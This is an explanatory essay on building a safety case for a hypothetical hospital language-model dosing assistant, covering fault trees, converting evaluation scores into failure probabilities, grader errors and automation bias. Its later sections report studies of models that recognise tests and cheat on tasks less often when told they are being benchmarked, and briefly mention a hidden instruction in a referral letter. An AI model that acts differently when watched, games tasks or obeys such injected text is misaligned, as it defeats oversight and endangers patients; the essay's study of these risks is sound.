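After the accidents, AECL carried out a new analysis, this time including software errors and giving every kind the same rate, one in 10,000 per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares this to using one failure rate for every part of a car. The new trees were still useful for showing which single failures and combinations of failures could cause harm. The analysis as a whole led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks to back up the software.

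A hospital could easily repeat the 1983 reasoning for a language model by leaving M out of its tree because the model had passed extensive tests. The tree would then contain only the errors of nurses, data feeds and checkers.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson and Turner write that most accidents are "system accidents", which result from complex interactions between components and activities. Leveson later developed STPA with Thomas, partly to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson argues that an analyst who uses a fault tree to look for failed parts will miss these accidents.

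The hospital assistant could have such an accident. A nurse types 41 kg, notices the slip and changes it to 14 kg within seconds, but the assistant has already begun a draft with the first weight. The model calculates correctly for 41 kg, and the checker uses the same weight and finds nothing wrong. The clinician sees a draft that has passed its check, next to the correct weight of 14 kg, and approves it. The clinician could have caught the error by redoing the calculation, but the software did what its designers specified, and the nurse had corrected the weight. An STPA analyst would have a good chance of finding this problem, because the method includes checking for information that arrives late.

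Defenders of fault trees can reply that such an interaction fits into the tree once somebody has found it. Pitale and colleagues already include failure paths for interactions between the blocks of a driving model, and Zeller's deficiencies aren't broken parts either. The hospital would add an event T, "the correction arrives after drafting has begun":

(M or I or U or T) and (C or O) and R

The tree now has eight minimal cut sets, including two new ones, {T, C, R} and {T, O, R}. If the software discards its draft whenever the weight changes, T cannot happen and only the original six remain.

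I think the reply works for T, but only because another method found T first. Fault trees can also barely represent time, according to CSIRO's *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency. T depends entirely on the order of two actions, which the tree shows only in the label. An analyst who changed the software's timing would have to remember to reconsider T.

The *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that fault trees and other traditional methods found, and many more. But the handbook is the method's own manual, and the longer list may include scenarios that hardly ever happen, since STPA doesn't estimate how likely they are. To decide whether T deserves attention before M, the hospital would still need the fault tree and numbers to put into it.

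## How does an evaluation score become a failure probability?

Each basic event in the fault tree needs a probability, but a model evaluation produces a score. To convert the score, the hospital has to decide which errors count as failures and what counts as one trial, choose test cases that resemble real use, grade the answers and allow for chance. The example throughout is event M, in which the model writes a harmful dose from correct data. Suppose the hospital wants to show that M happens in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 drafts, a probability of 0.002. As before, all figures about the hospital are invented.

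### Which errors count, and per what?

A score usually treats all errors alike. If 30 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, but 29 of these are clumsy wording or harmless rounding, the model scores 97 per cent even though M has happened only once. The graders need the hospital's definition of a harmful dose before they start, because settling it afterwards may tempt them to reclassify an awkward failure as harmless.

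The unit matters just as much. If each draft independently has a 0.002 probability of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful draft in a shift of 20 is 1 − 0.998^20, or about 0.039. A year with 10,000 drafts would include about 20 harmful ones. The fault tree uses the probability per draft because the checker and the clinician examine one draft at a time.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes the next n tasks without a failure. If each task succeeds with probability θ, this is

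R(n) = θ^n

The formula assumes that the tasks don't influence each other, which is reasonable if each one starts in a fresh session. In a long conversation an early mistake can cause later ones, so it is safer to treat the whole conversation as one trial.

The evaluation also has to allow the same number of attempts as real use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on a set of Python exercises 47.1 per cent of the time when only its first answer counted, and 49.4 per cent when any of three answers could pass. The clinician sees one draft, so the hospital should count only the first answer.

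### Test cases that resemble real use

Developers often test a model on hard or suspicious cases to find its faults. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) contrasts this with acceptance testing, which uses cases that resemble ordinary use to estimate how often the model will fail.

The number of faults in a system is weak evidence of how often it fails. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

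A dosing benchmark full of hard cases could therefore make M look too likely, and one full of textbook cases could make it look too rare. Suppose the model writes a harmful dose in 0.1 per cent of routine cases and in 1 per cent of rare ones, such as very premature babies. If the test consists of 90 per cent routine and 10 per cent rare cases, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

This is just under the hospital's limit of 0.2 per cent. But if 30 per cent of the drafts in actual use are for rare cases, the rate is

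0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% = 0.37%

The model now misses the target by a wide margin, even though the model and its answers haven't changed. To make this correction, the hospital needs each group's error rate and share of real drafts, and it can count the shares in its own records. It can also include a much larger share of rare cases in the test than it normally sees, to estimate their error rates better, and then reweight the results. Reweighting cannot help with cases that nobody tested. If the test included no children on dialysis, the hospital has no results for them to reweight.

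Even within one kind of case, the wording can matter. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt but not its meaning changed the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That model is old, and the result doesn't show how often users would choose a bad format. But it is a good reason to test with nurses' actual notes, including their abbreviations, instead of a developer's tidy versions.

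### Graders that miss errors

The hospital can grade the dose with an ordinary program that compares the draft with a pharmacist's answer. Free text, such as a warning about an interaction with another drug, is harder to grade. Pharmacists could read every draft, but developers increasingly use a second language model as the grader, or judge, because it is cheaper.

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, examine whether a language model's verdicts as a judge can serve as safety evidence. In their demonstration, one language model plays an anaesthetist and writes a patient's risk assessment before surgery. Other models play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own assessments from the same record. The judge then compares the anaesthetist's assessment with each specialist's and scores it out of 100. Coverage of the specialist's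 risks and handling of critical items count for 30 points each, correctness for 20, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions for 10 each.

Suppose the anaesthetist model lists nine of a specialist's ten risks but misses a critical one. The rules allow it at most 40 per cent of the points for critical items, so with full marks elsewhere it would score 27 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 79, a "medium" grade. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total at 69 after such a miss and send the case to a human. But the cap works only if the specialist model has listed the risk. One of their examples is a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently vulnerable to high levels of oxygen. If both models omit this risk, their answers match and the judge finds no discrepancy to penalise.

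Clegg and colleagues also found that the judge's description of its own calculation did not match the instructions it was using. They conclude that a model's account of how it reached a score is not enough to support a safety claim, and that the calculation should run in ordinary code that people can trace. Omissions remain the hardest problem because people can currently find them only by comparing the output with the source by hand. The paper shows how such a judge can fail but gives no error rates.

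The hospital can measure its grader by planting errors. If pharmacists plant 200 errors, each a harmful dose or a missing warning, and the grader catches 160, it misses 20 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, or the estimate will be too optimistic. Checking the grader with a second model is a weaker test because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

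False alarms do less damage than missed harmful drafts, because the pharmacists recheck drafts that are flagged but not drafts that pass. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of 1,500 drafts, the pharmacists have 15 drafts to recheck.

### What a clean test supports

If the model writes no harmful dose in any of the n test cases, the best single estimate of M is zero, but that estimate should not be used in a fault tree. The largest probability still compatible with the result is more useful.

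If the true probability of failure is p, all n independent cases pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To support a failure probability below 0.002, the hospital needs about 3/0.002 = 1,500 cases without a failure. At five minutes per case, a pharmacist would need 125 hours to grade them.

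A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. With 1,500 cases, the limit becomes 0.0032, and the hospital would need roughly 2,400 cases in total, with no second failure, to get back to 0.002. If the developer corrects the error, the hospital needs to test the corrected model on fresh cases, because a model adjusted to pass the original 1,500 may still fail on others.

All of this assumes a perfect grader. If the grader misses 20 per cent of harmful doses, the probability that a case fails and the grader notices is only 0.8p. Setting 0.8p equal to 3/n gives

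p ≈ 3/(0.8 × 1,500) = 0.0025

and the hospital would need 1,875 clean cases to reach 0.002. The 20 per cent is itself an estimate from 200 planted errors. Allowing for that as well would raise the limit a little further, and two 95 per cent limits together hold with less than 95 per cent confidence.

The mix of cases can matter even more. Suppose the 1,500 clean cases consisted of 1,350 routine and 150 rare ones. For the rare cases alone, the limit is 3/150, or 2 per cent. The model could therefore fail on 2 per cent of rare cases and never on routine ones, and still be consistent with the test result. If rare cases make up 30 per cent of real use, the overall failure probability would then be 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, three times the target. The hospital could fix this by testing 450 rare cases and 1,050 routine ones, the same mix as in real use.

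Related cases also weaken the result. If the 1,500 drafts came from 150 children with ten drafts each, and the model tended to get all of a child's doses right or all of them wrong, the test would contain closer to 150 independent cases than 1,500. If it always did so, the limit would be 0.02.

When a test does find failures, the decision still depends on the upper limit rather than the estimate. In Zhao's invented example, a customer-support service will be accepted only if the upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. The estimate is 1.8 per cent, but the upper limit is 2.9 per cent, so the service doesn't pass. Its true failure rate may still be below 2.5 per cent, and a larger test could show that.

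### HIP-LLM: borrowing evidence between related tasks

Small groups of cases are a problem because their limits are so wide. HIP-LLM, the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, addresses this by using evidence from related groups. It is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a probability distribution for the success rate and updates it as results come in.

For a single group, the belief before the test (the prior) is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like imaginary earlier results, with α successes and β failures. If the model then gets C of N cases right, the revised belief is

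Beta(α + C, β + N − C)

If the hospital uses a prior that treats every success rate as equally plausible (α = β = 1), 1,500 cases without a failure again give a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.002 for the probability of failure. The choice of approach therefore makes little difference for a simple test with no failures.

HIP-LLM arranges the groups in levels. In the hospital, antibiotics could be one domain, with newborns and older children as subdomains. The subdomains share an expected success rate μ and a strength ν, which expresses how similar they are likely to be. For given values of μ and ν, the estimate for a subdomain is

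(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose the model gets 38 of 40 newborn cases right, or 95 per cent, while μ is 99 per cent. With a strength of 100, the estimate for newborns is (38 + 99)/140, or about 97.9 per cent. With a strength of 30, it is 96.7 per cent. If the model got 3,800 of 4,000 newborn cases right, even a strength of 100 would move the estimate only to 95.1 per cent.

The method gives μ and ν each a probability distribution, so the assessor does not have to supply exact values. It updates these distributions using data from all the subdomains in the domain. The assessor can also give ranges for the distributions' settings. The software repeats the calculation for many settings within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results, which show how much the answer depends on the assessor's beliefs. This is the "imprecise probability" in the method's name. Finally, the method weights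 the results for the subdomains and domains by the operational profile and adds them up.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. They used two sets of programming tasks and two of reading questions, BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (multiple-choice questions from high-school reading tests). They then varied the share of RACE-H among the reading questions. The last two columns below are plain weighted averages of their scores:

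| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 84.6% |

On BoolQ the two models are nearly equal, but a user who mostly has questions like those in RACE-H would find GPT-4o far less reliable. However, the table of scores puts GPT-4o last on RACE-H by a wide margin, while the discussion of the same test ranks it second. The principle holds either way, but the size of the difference depends on which ranking is correct.

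The HIP-LLM paper also compares its method with simpler ones on simulated data with a known true reliability of 0.586. With small samples, all the methods came within about 0.016 of that value. A simple Bayesian estimate without pooling was off by 0.0127 when it took the task mix from dataset sizes, and by 0.0078 when it had the true mix. In this simulation, knowing the operational profile helped more than choosing a more elaborate method. The results for large samples are less trustworthy, because two of HIP-LLM's medians lie outside their own 90 per cent intervals, which should be impossible.

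In a safety case, borrowing evidence can hide a group that needs attention. In the hospital example, it raised the estimate for newborns from 95 to nearly 98 per cent because the model does well with older children. That increase would be misleading if newborns are harder for the model. The hospital could use the pooled estimate for planning and still require a separate limit for newborns. HIP-LLM assumes a perfect grader, so its estimate also needs the correction for missed errors.

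### Reliability for whom?

If the probability of failure depends on the mix of tasks, it also depends on the user. Zhao argues that a model has no single reliability, and that each claim about reliability should name the users, the service they need, the failures that count and the exact version of the system. The system includes the prompt, filters and data sources as well as the model.

The hospital's figure of 0.37 per cent is an average over its wards. In a neonatal unit where 70 per cent of drafts are for rare cases, the rate would be 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1% = 0.73%. On a general ward with 5 per cent rare cases, it would be about 0.15 per cent. Only the general ward would meet the limit of 0.2 per cent, but a decision based on the average would treat both the same.

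Users can also differ in what they need. A refusal to draft a dose might be acceptable on a ward with a pharmacist nearby, but a failure at night when nobody else is available. So two assessors could calculate different failure rates from the same answers without either being wrong.

Zhao's paper is a research agenda and contains no new data. Its main numerical evidence for differences between users is the GPT-4o result above, which used assumed task mixes. How much reliability differs between real groups of users is still largely unmeasured. Another objection is practical, since testing each ward separately would take 1,500 clean cases per ward. One answer is to test by type of case and reweight the results for each ward, which works if the model does equally well on the same type of case in every ward.

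### Updating the estimate after release

Once the assistant is in use, pharmacists can audit a random sample of its drafts and add the results to the test results. Incident reports can't replace this audit because they include only the errors that somebody noticed. The audit should examine each draft as the model wrote it, before the checker or clinician changes anything.

With α and β both starting at 1, the 1,500 clean test cases give the hospital an upper limit of 0.002 on the failure probability. If the pharmacists then audit 3,000 drafts and find one harmful dose, adding 2,999 successes and one failure to the Beta distribution lowers the limit to about 0.001. The hospital can therefore be more confident than before, even though it has found its first failure.

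If the audit finds 12 harmful doses instead, the hospital shouldn't combine the data, which would give an upper limit of about 0.0043. At the audit's failure rate of 0.4 per cent, a run of 1,500 cases with no harmful doses would occur only about once in 400 attempts. Something probably differs between the test and the ward, such as the patients, the wording of the notes or the version of the model. Until somebody finds the reason, the hospital should use the upper limit from the audit alone, about 0.0065.

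The choice of prior can matter a lot when failures are rare, and few people can honestly specify a whole probability distribution for their beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference, one of the methods Zhao recommends from older work on software, lets assessors state only what they can defend, for example "I am 50 per cent confident that M is below 0.0005", perhaps because an earlier version of the model did that well. Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

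For a clean test and a target of 0.002, the worst such prior is easy to find. It places half of the belief exactly at 0.0005, the least favourable value the statement allows for that half, and the other half just above 0.002, where failures are too frequent but a clean test is still as likely as possible. After 1,500 clean cases, the confidence that M is no higher than 0.002 is

0.5 × 0.9995^1500 / (0.5 × 0.9995^1500 + 0.5 × 0.998^1500) ≈ 0.90

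The hospital would need about 460 more clean cases to reach 95 per cent, but it would no longer have to defend the details of a curve that nobody could justify. It would still have to defend the 50 per cent, and a new model version that is better on average may be worse at paediatric doses.

### Attackers

The calculation assumes that cases arrive more or less at random from the operational profile, but an attacker chooses them. If one input in a million makes the assistant write a harmful dose, 1,500 random cases would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so their past success rate may not last.

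Zhao proposes keeping the two claims separate. The failure probability covers ordinary use, while the security claim needs its own worst-case reasoning and tests in which specialists try to break the system. In the hospital, an attack might be a hidden instruction in a referral letter that the assistant reads. The fault tree could have a separate branch for such attacks. A barrier such as a fixed maximum dose is especially valuable there because it doesn't depend on why the model wrote the draft. However, the attacker may look for a harmful dose below the maximum.

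### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less useful if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest one scored highest.

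This shows that models can recognise tests when somebody asks them to. The evidence is mixed on whether they behave differently as a result. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study from November 2026 by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. In 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 23 per cent in real use. But they did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

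A likely reason is that many models misidentified the purpose of the test. Models that identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that treated it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately.

A small experiment from the same month had the opposite result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the first line of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

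Other studies found smaller effects. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models, and that this had at most a small effect on the models' answers. But a model can recognise a test without writing it down, so these statements are an incomplete measure of test awareness.

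None of these studies measured dosing errors, and there is less reason to expect an effect on arithmetic than on cheating. If harmful doses were five times as common in real use as in the test, roughly the difference that peralice found for cheating, the hospital's limit of 0.002 would become 0.01. No general correction factor exists, because even the direction of the difference between tests and real use varies.

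More realistic tests are the usual answer, and they help, but Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic does not consider them sufficient, because models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. The hospital can do better by running the assistant on live cases for a few weeks while clinicians prescribe without seeing its drafts, then having pharmacists grade the drafts. Because the model receives the same inputs through the same software as in normal use, it has few clues that it is being tested. This removes the most obvious differences between the test and the ward, but it would not rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only until people trust it.

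### Very low targets

Under the rule of 3/n, a lower probability takes more clean cases to support. To support a rate of one harmful draft in ten million, the hospital would need 30 million clean cases, which would take 3,000 years at 10,000 drafts a year. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets a threshold of one in ten million for the annual probability of a catastrophe. Supporting that would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

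Testing where failures are most likely can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the hospital has good reason to believe that all the risk lies in 1 per cent of cases. If it tests 1,500 of those and finds no harmful dose, the limit on the probability of a harmful dose is 0.002 for those cases and 0.01 × 0.002, or one in 50,000, for all cases. With random cases, the same limit would take 150,000 tests. The reduction depends on the belief that the other 99 per cent of cases are safe, and the 1,500 tests provide no evidence for that.

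The model alone doesn't have to meet such a target. A harmful dose reaches the child only if the checker and the clinician fail too, so a model with a limit of 0.002 can be part of a much safer system. Some barriers also need less testing than the model, because engineers can inspect a short program with fixed dose limits line by line.

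## How are user errors counted?

Two of the six basic events in the hospital's fault tree are human errors: the nurse types a wrong weight (U), and the clinician misses a harmful draft (R). The hospital can run a language model on 1,500 cases overnight, but it can't easily have nurses type 1,500 weights under realistic conditions. A nurse who knows someone is watching will also probably take more care than usual. Engineers disagree about whether user errors should be given probabilities.

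### Which errors the maker has to deal with

Psychologists distinguish slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, a person intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. In a lapse, the person forgets to do it. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan was wrong. People also depart from instructions on purpose, usually to save time and occasionally to do harm.

| Type | Example in the hospital | Does the maker have to deal with it? |
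|---|---|---|
| Slip | The nurse means to type 14 kg and types 41 | Yes |
| Lapse | A colleague interrupts the nurse, who forgets to enter the new weight | Yes |
| Mistake | The nurse believes that the field takes pounds | Yes |
| Foreseeable misuse | The nurse copies the weight from the last visit because the scale is at the other end of the ward | Yes, as far as reasonably possible |
| Abnormal use | Somebody enters a false weight to obtain extra morphine and steal it | Only until no further reasonable design measure is left |

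IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices, classifies slips, lapses and mistakes as use errors and counts them as part of normal use. The maker therefore has to look for them and reduce their risks through the design. The standard's process does not cover controlling the risks of abnormal use. Makers address foreseeable misuse in their general risk management. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that makers evaluate such misuse as far as possible and warn against it in the labelling.

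Whether a deliberate act counts as abnormal use depends partly on what the maker has done about it. FDA revised its definitions in August 2026 to bring them closer to the international standards. Research Collective, a medical device usability company, summarises the new definition of abnormal use as a deliberate violation of normal use that the maker can't reasonably control any further through the user interface. A nurse who copies an old weight does so deliberately, but the software could show the weight's date or refuse one more than a week old. A maker that has done neither can't dismiss the shortcut as abnormal use.

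The standard says "use error" instead of "user error" because the user is often not the only cause. If a weight field shows no unit, some nurses will eventually enter pounds, however careful they are. The wording affects what people do after an accident, since an investigator who blames the user is likely to recommend more training. The FDA considers design changes usually more effective than training or labelling, because people forget their training and may not have the label at hand.

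### Estimating the probability of an error

Human reliability analysis assigns probabilities to user errors, much as engineers assign failure probabilities to valves. The first widely used method was the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a task into steps and identifies how each could go wrong. For example, somebody might skip a step, do it too late, choose the wrong control or enter too large an amount. Each error gets a base probability from the tables that Swain and H. E. Guttmann published in 1983. The analyst then adjusts this probability for working conditions and for the chance that somebody notices the error in time.

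SPAR-H, a later and simpler method from the Idaho National Laboratory, has two base rates. The probability of error is 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is going on, and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by a factor for each of eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of the interface. Each factor is 1 under ordinary conditions. For an action, a poor interface and barely enough time each multiply the probability by 10.

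For event U, suppose that the nurse is in a hurry and that the screen shows no unit and has a tiny decimal point. SPAR-H analysts often rate a whole task at once, but separate steps make it easier to see where the errors come from:

- The nurse misreads the scale: 0.001
- The nurse types the weight wrongly: 0.001 × 10 (poor interface) × 10 (barely enough time) = 0.1
- The nurse compares the screen with the scale and overlooks the error: 0.5 (an invented figure)

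A wrong weight stays in the record if either of the first two errors occurs and the comparison fails:

P(U) ≈ (0.001 + 0.1) × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

That is one wrong weight in 20. But another analyst might decide that the nurse has enough time and is only under high stress, for which the factor is 2. The probability of the typing error is then 0.02, and P(U) falls to about 0.01. Two reasonable descriptions of the same ward therefore give results that differ by a factor of nearly five.

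The comparison between designs depends less on the analysts' assumptions than the estimate of P(U) itself does. If the hospital improves the screen so that its factor drops from 10 to 1, P(U) falls by 89 per cent under the first analyst's assumptions and by 86 per cent under the second's. Both analysts would recommend the new screen, although neither could say with much confidence how many wrong weights would remain.

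Swain and Guttmann drew their base rates partly from plant data and partly from expert judgement. Much of SPAR-H came from earlier methods, including THERP, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan tested THERP and two other methods by asking 30 British practitioners to estimate error probabilities that he already knew. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is better than guessing, but even for one of these estimates, a figure of 0.01 means the true probability could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1. The tables also describe people who read gauges and operate switches in industrial plants, and nobody has shown that they fit nurses who work with a language model.

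These methods are most useful for emergencies that happen too rarely to count. Nurses type in weights every day, so the hospital can measure the error rate directly. Suppose it weighs 500 children again and finds 4 entries that are wrong by enough to make a dose harmful. The estimated error rate is 0.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1.8 per cent. This rules out the first analyst's 5 per cent and is consistent with the second's 1 per cent.

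### Ranking tasks by severity instead

The FDA doesn't ask makers for such calculations. It says the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many use errors can't be anticipated until people try the device. It therefore relies mainly on the severity of the possible harm. It calls a task critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could cause serious harm.

These statements come from the 2016 text. FDA issued a new version in August 2026, but Research Collective says the central framework is intact, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations have not changed. Neither company lists any change to the reasoning about probability.

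To find the critical tasks, the maker breaks the use of the device into steps, as in THERP. FDA's example is a blood glucose meter, with seven steps from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. For each step, the maker asks what errors a user could make, what might cause them, what harm could follow and how to prevent it. In the hospital, typing the weight and reviewing the draft are critical tasks, while changing the text size on the screen probably isn't one.

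There is a good argument for leaving probabilities out at this stage. A maker who wants to avoid an expensive redesign can multiply several small numbers until a fatal error looks negligible, much as AECL assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to a computer error in the Therac-25. If severity alone decides which errors need attention, the maker can't use a low probability to dismiss a fatal error.

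Severity doesn't show which of two critical tasks goes wrong more often, though. Suppose nurses type a wrong weight once in 100 entries and clinicians miss 30 of every 100 harmful drafts. Both tasks would have the same severity rank, but the hospital would want to know the difference before deciding how much to rely on the clinician. FDA recommends fault trees for finding use-related hazards, which can be done without numbers, but a safety case with a numerical acceptance criterion needs error rates. The hospital can use severity to choose which tasks to study, then count the errors people make in them.

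### Watching people use the device

The FDA recommends that makers finish development with a human factors validation test, in which people who represent the intended users try the final design. For the hospital assistant, nurses and clinicians would work through realistic cases with the usual noise and interruptions and without help from the makers. Observers would record errors and near misses, then ask the participants what they were thinking.

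Such tests are necessary because use errors often surprise analysts, as FDA notes. A maker who skips the earlier, informal tests may discover a design flaw only during the validation test. FDA would then treat that test as another development test, so the maker would have to fix the design and validate it again.

Makers commonly test 15 people from each distinct group of users. If none of the 15 makes a certain error, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability follows from the same reasoning as for the model's clean test:

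(1 − p)^15 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

So the result is compatible with an error that nearly one user in five would make. The shortcut 3/n gives 0.20 because it is less accurate for small samples. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the maker would need 299 people without an error. Having each of 15 nurses type 20 weights would not be enough, because the 300 entries would not be independent trials.

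The test is still good at finding serious interface flaws. A flaw that misleads one user in five has a chance of 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96 per cent, of showing up at least once among 15 people. For a flaw that misleads one user in 50, the chance is only about 26 per cent. A maker can therefore use a validation test without errors as evidence that the design has no flaw that misleads many users, but shouldn't use it to justify entering zero, or any other small number, in the fault tree.

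### How well people check an AI's advice

Event R differs from typing a weight because the clinician is checking work they did not do, and automation bias can weaken that check. A randomised trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested this with a language model. Its protocol is *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), and a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives the results.

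The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

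| | Unchanged advice | Advice with errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

The advice was optional, and about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on the cases with flawed advice was probably larger than the overall difference of 14 points. If the averages cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three with correct advice, the difference on the other three was 28 points.

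However, the comparison group had correct advice, and the trial had no group without advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from correct advice helping the comparison group. A physician who ignored a wrong suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis alone would also have lowered the score of the group given wrong suggestions. Showing that wrong advice is worse than none requires a baseline without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

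Radiologists have had even higher error rates. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
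|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, gives an example with a lower error rate, in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. It also cites a study of electronic prescribing, the setting closest to the hospital assistant, in which erroneous software alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

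Showing users how reliable a model's advice is may reduce their errors. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to large. It also depends on the three models detecting the error. If they miss it and the light turns green, the clinician may be even less likely to check the advice.

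### Trusting the machine too little

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some physicians probably disregarded correct suggestions, although others may have asked the model poor questions, as the Oxford participants did.

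Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. A hospital would choose such experts to review the drafts.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists automation bias and algorithm aversion as separate hazards. Its STPA of a clinician working with a diagnosis system found 12 unsafe control actions, including accepting a diagnosis without verifying it and disregarding the system entirely, and describes 22 scenarios that could lead to such actions. This was a desk analysis without clinicians, so it can help a hospital find causes of R but not estimate R's probability.

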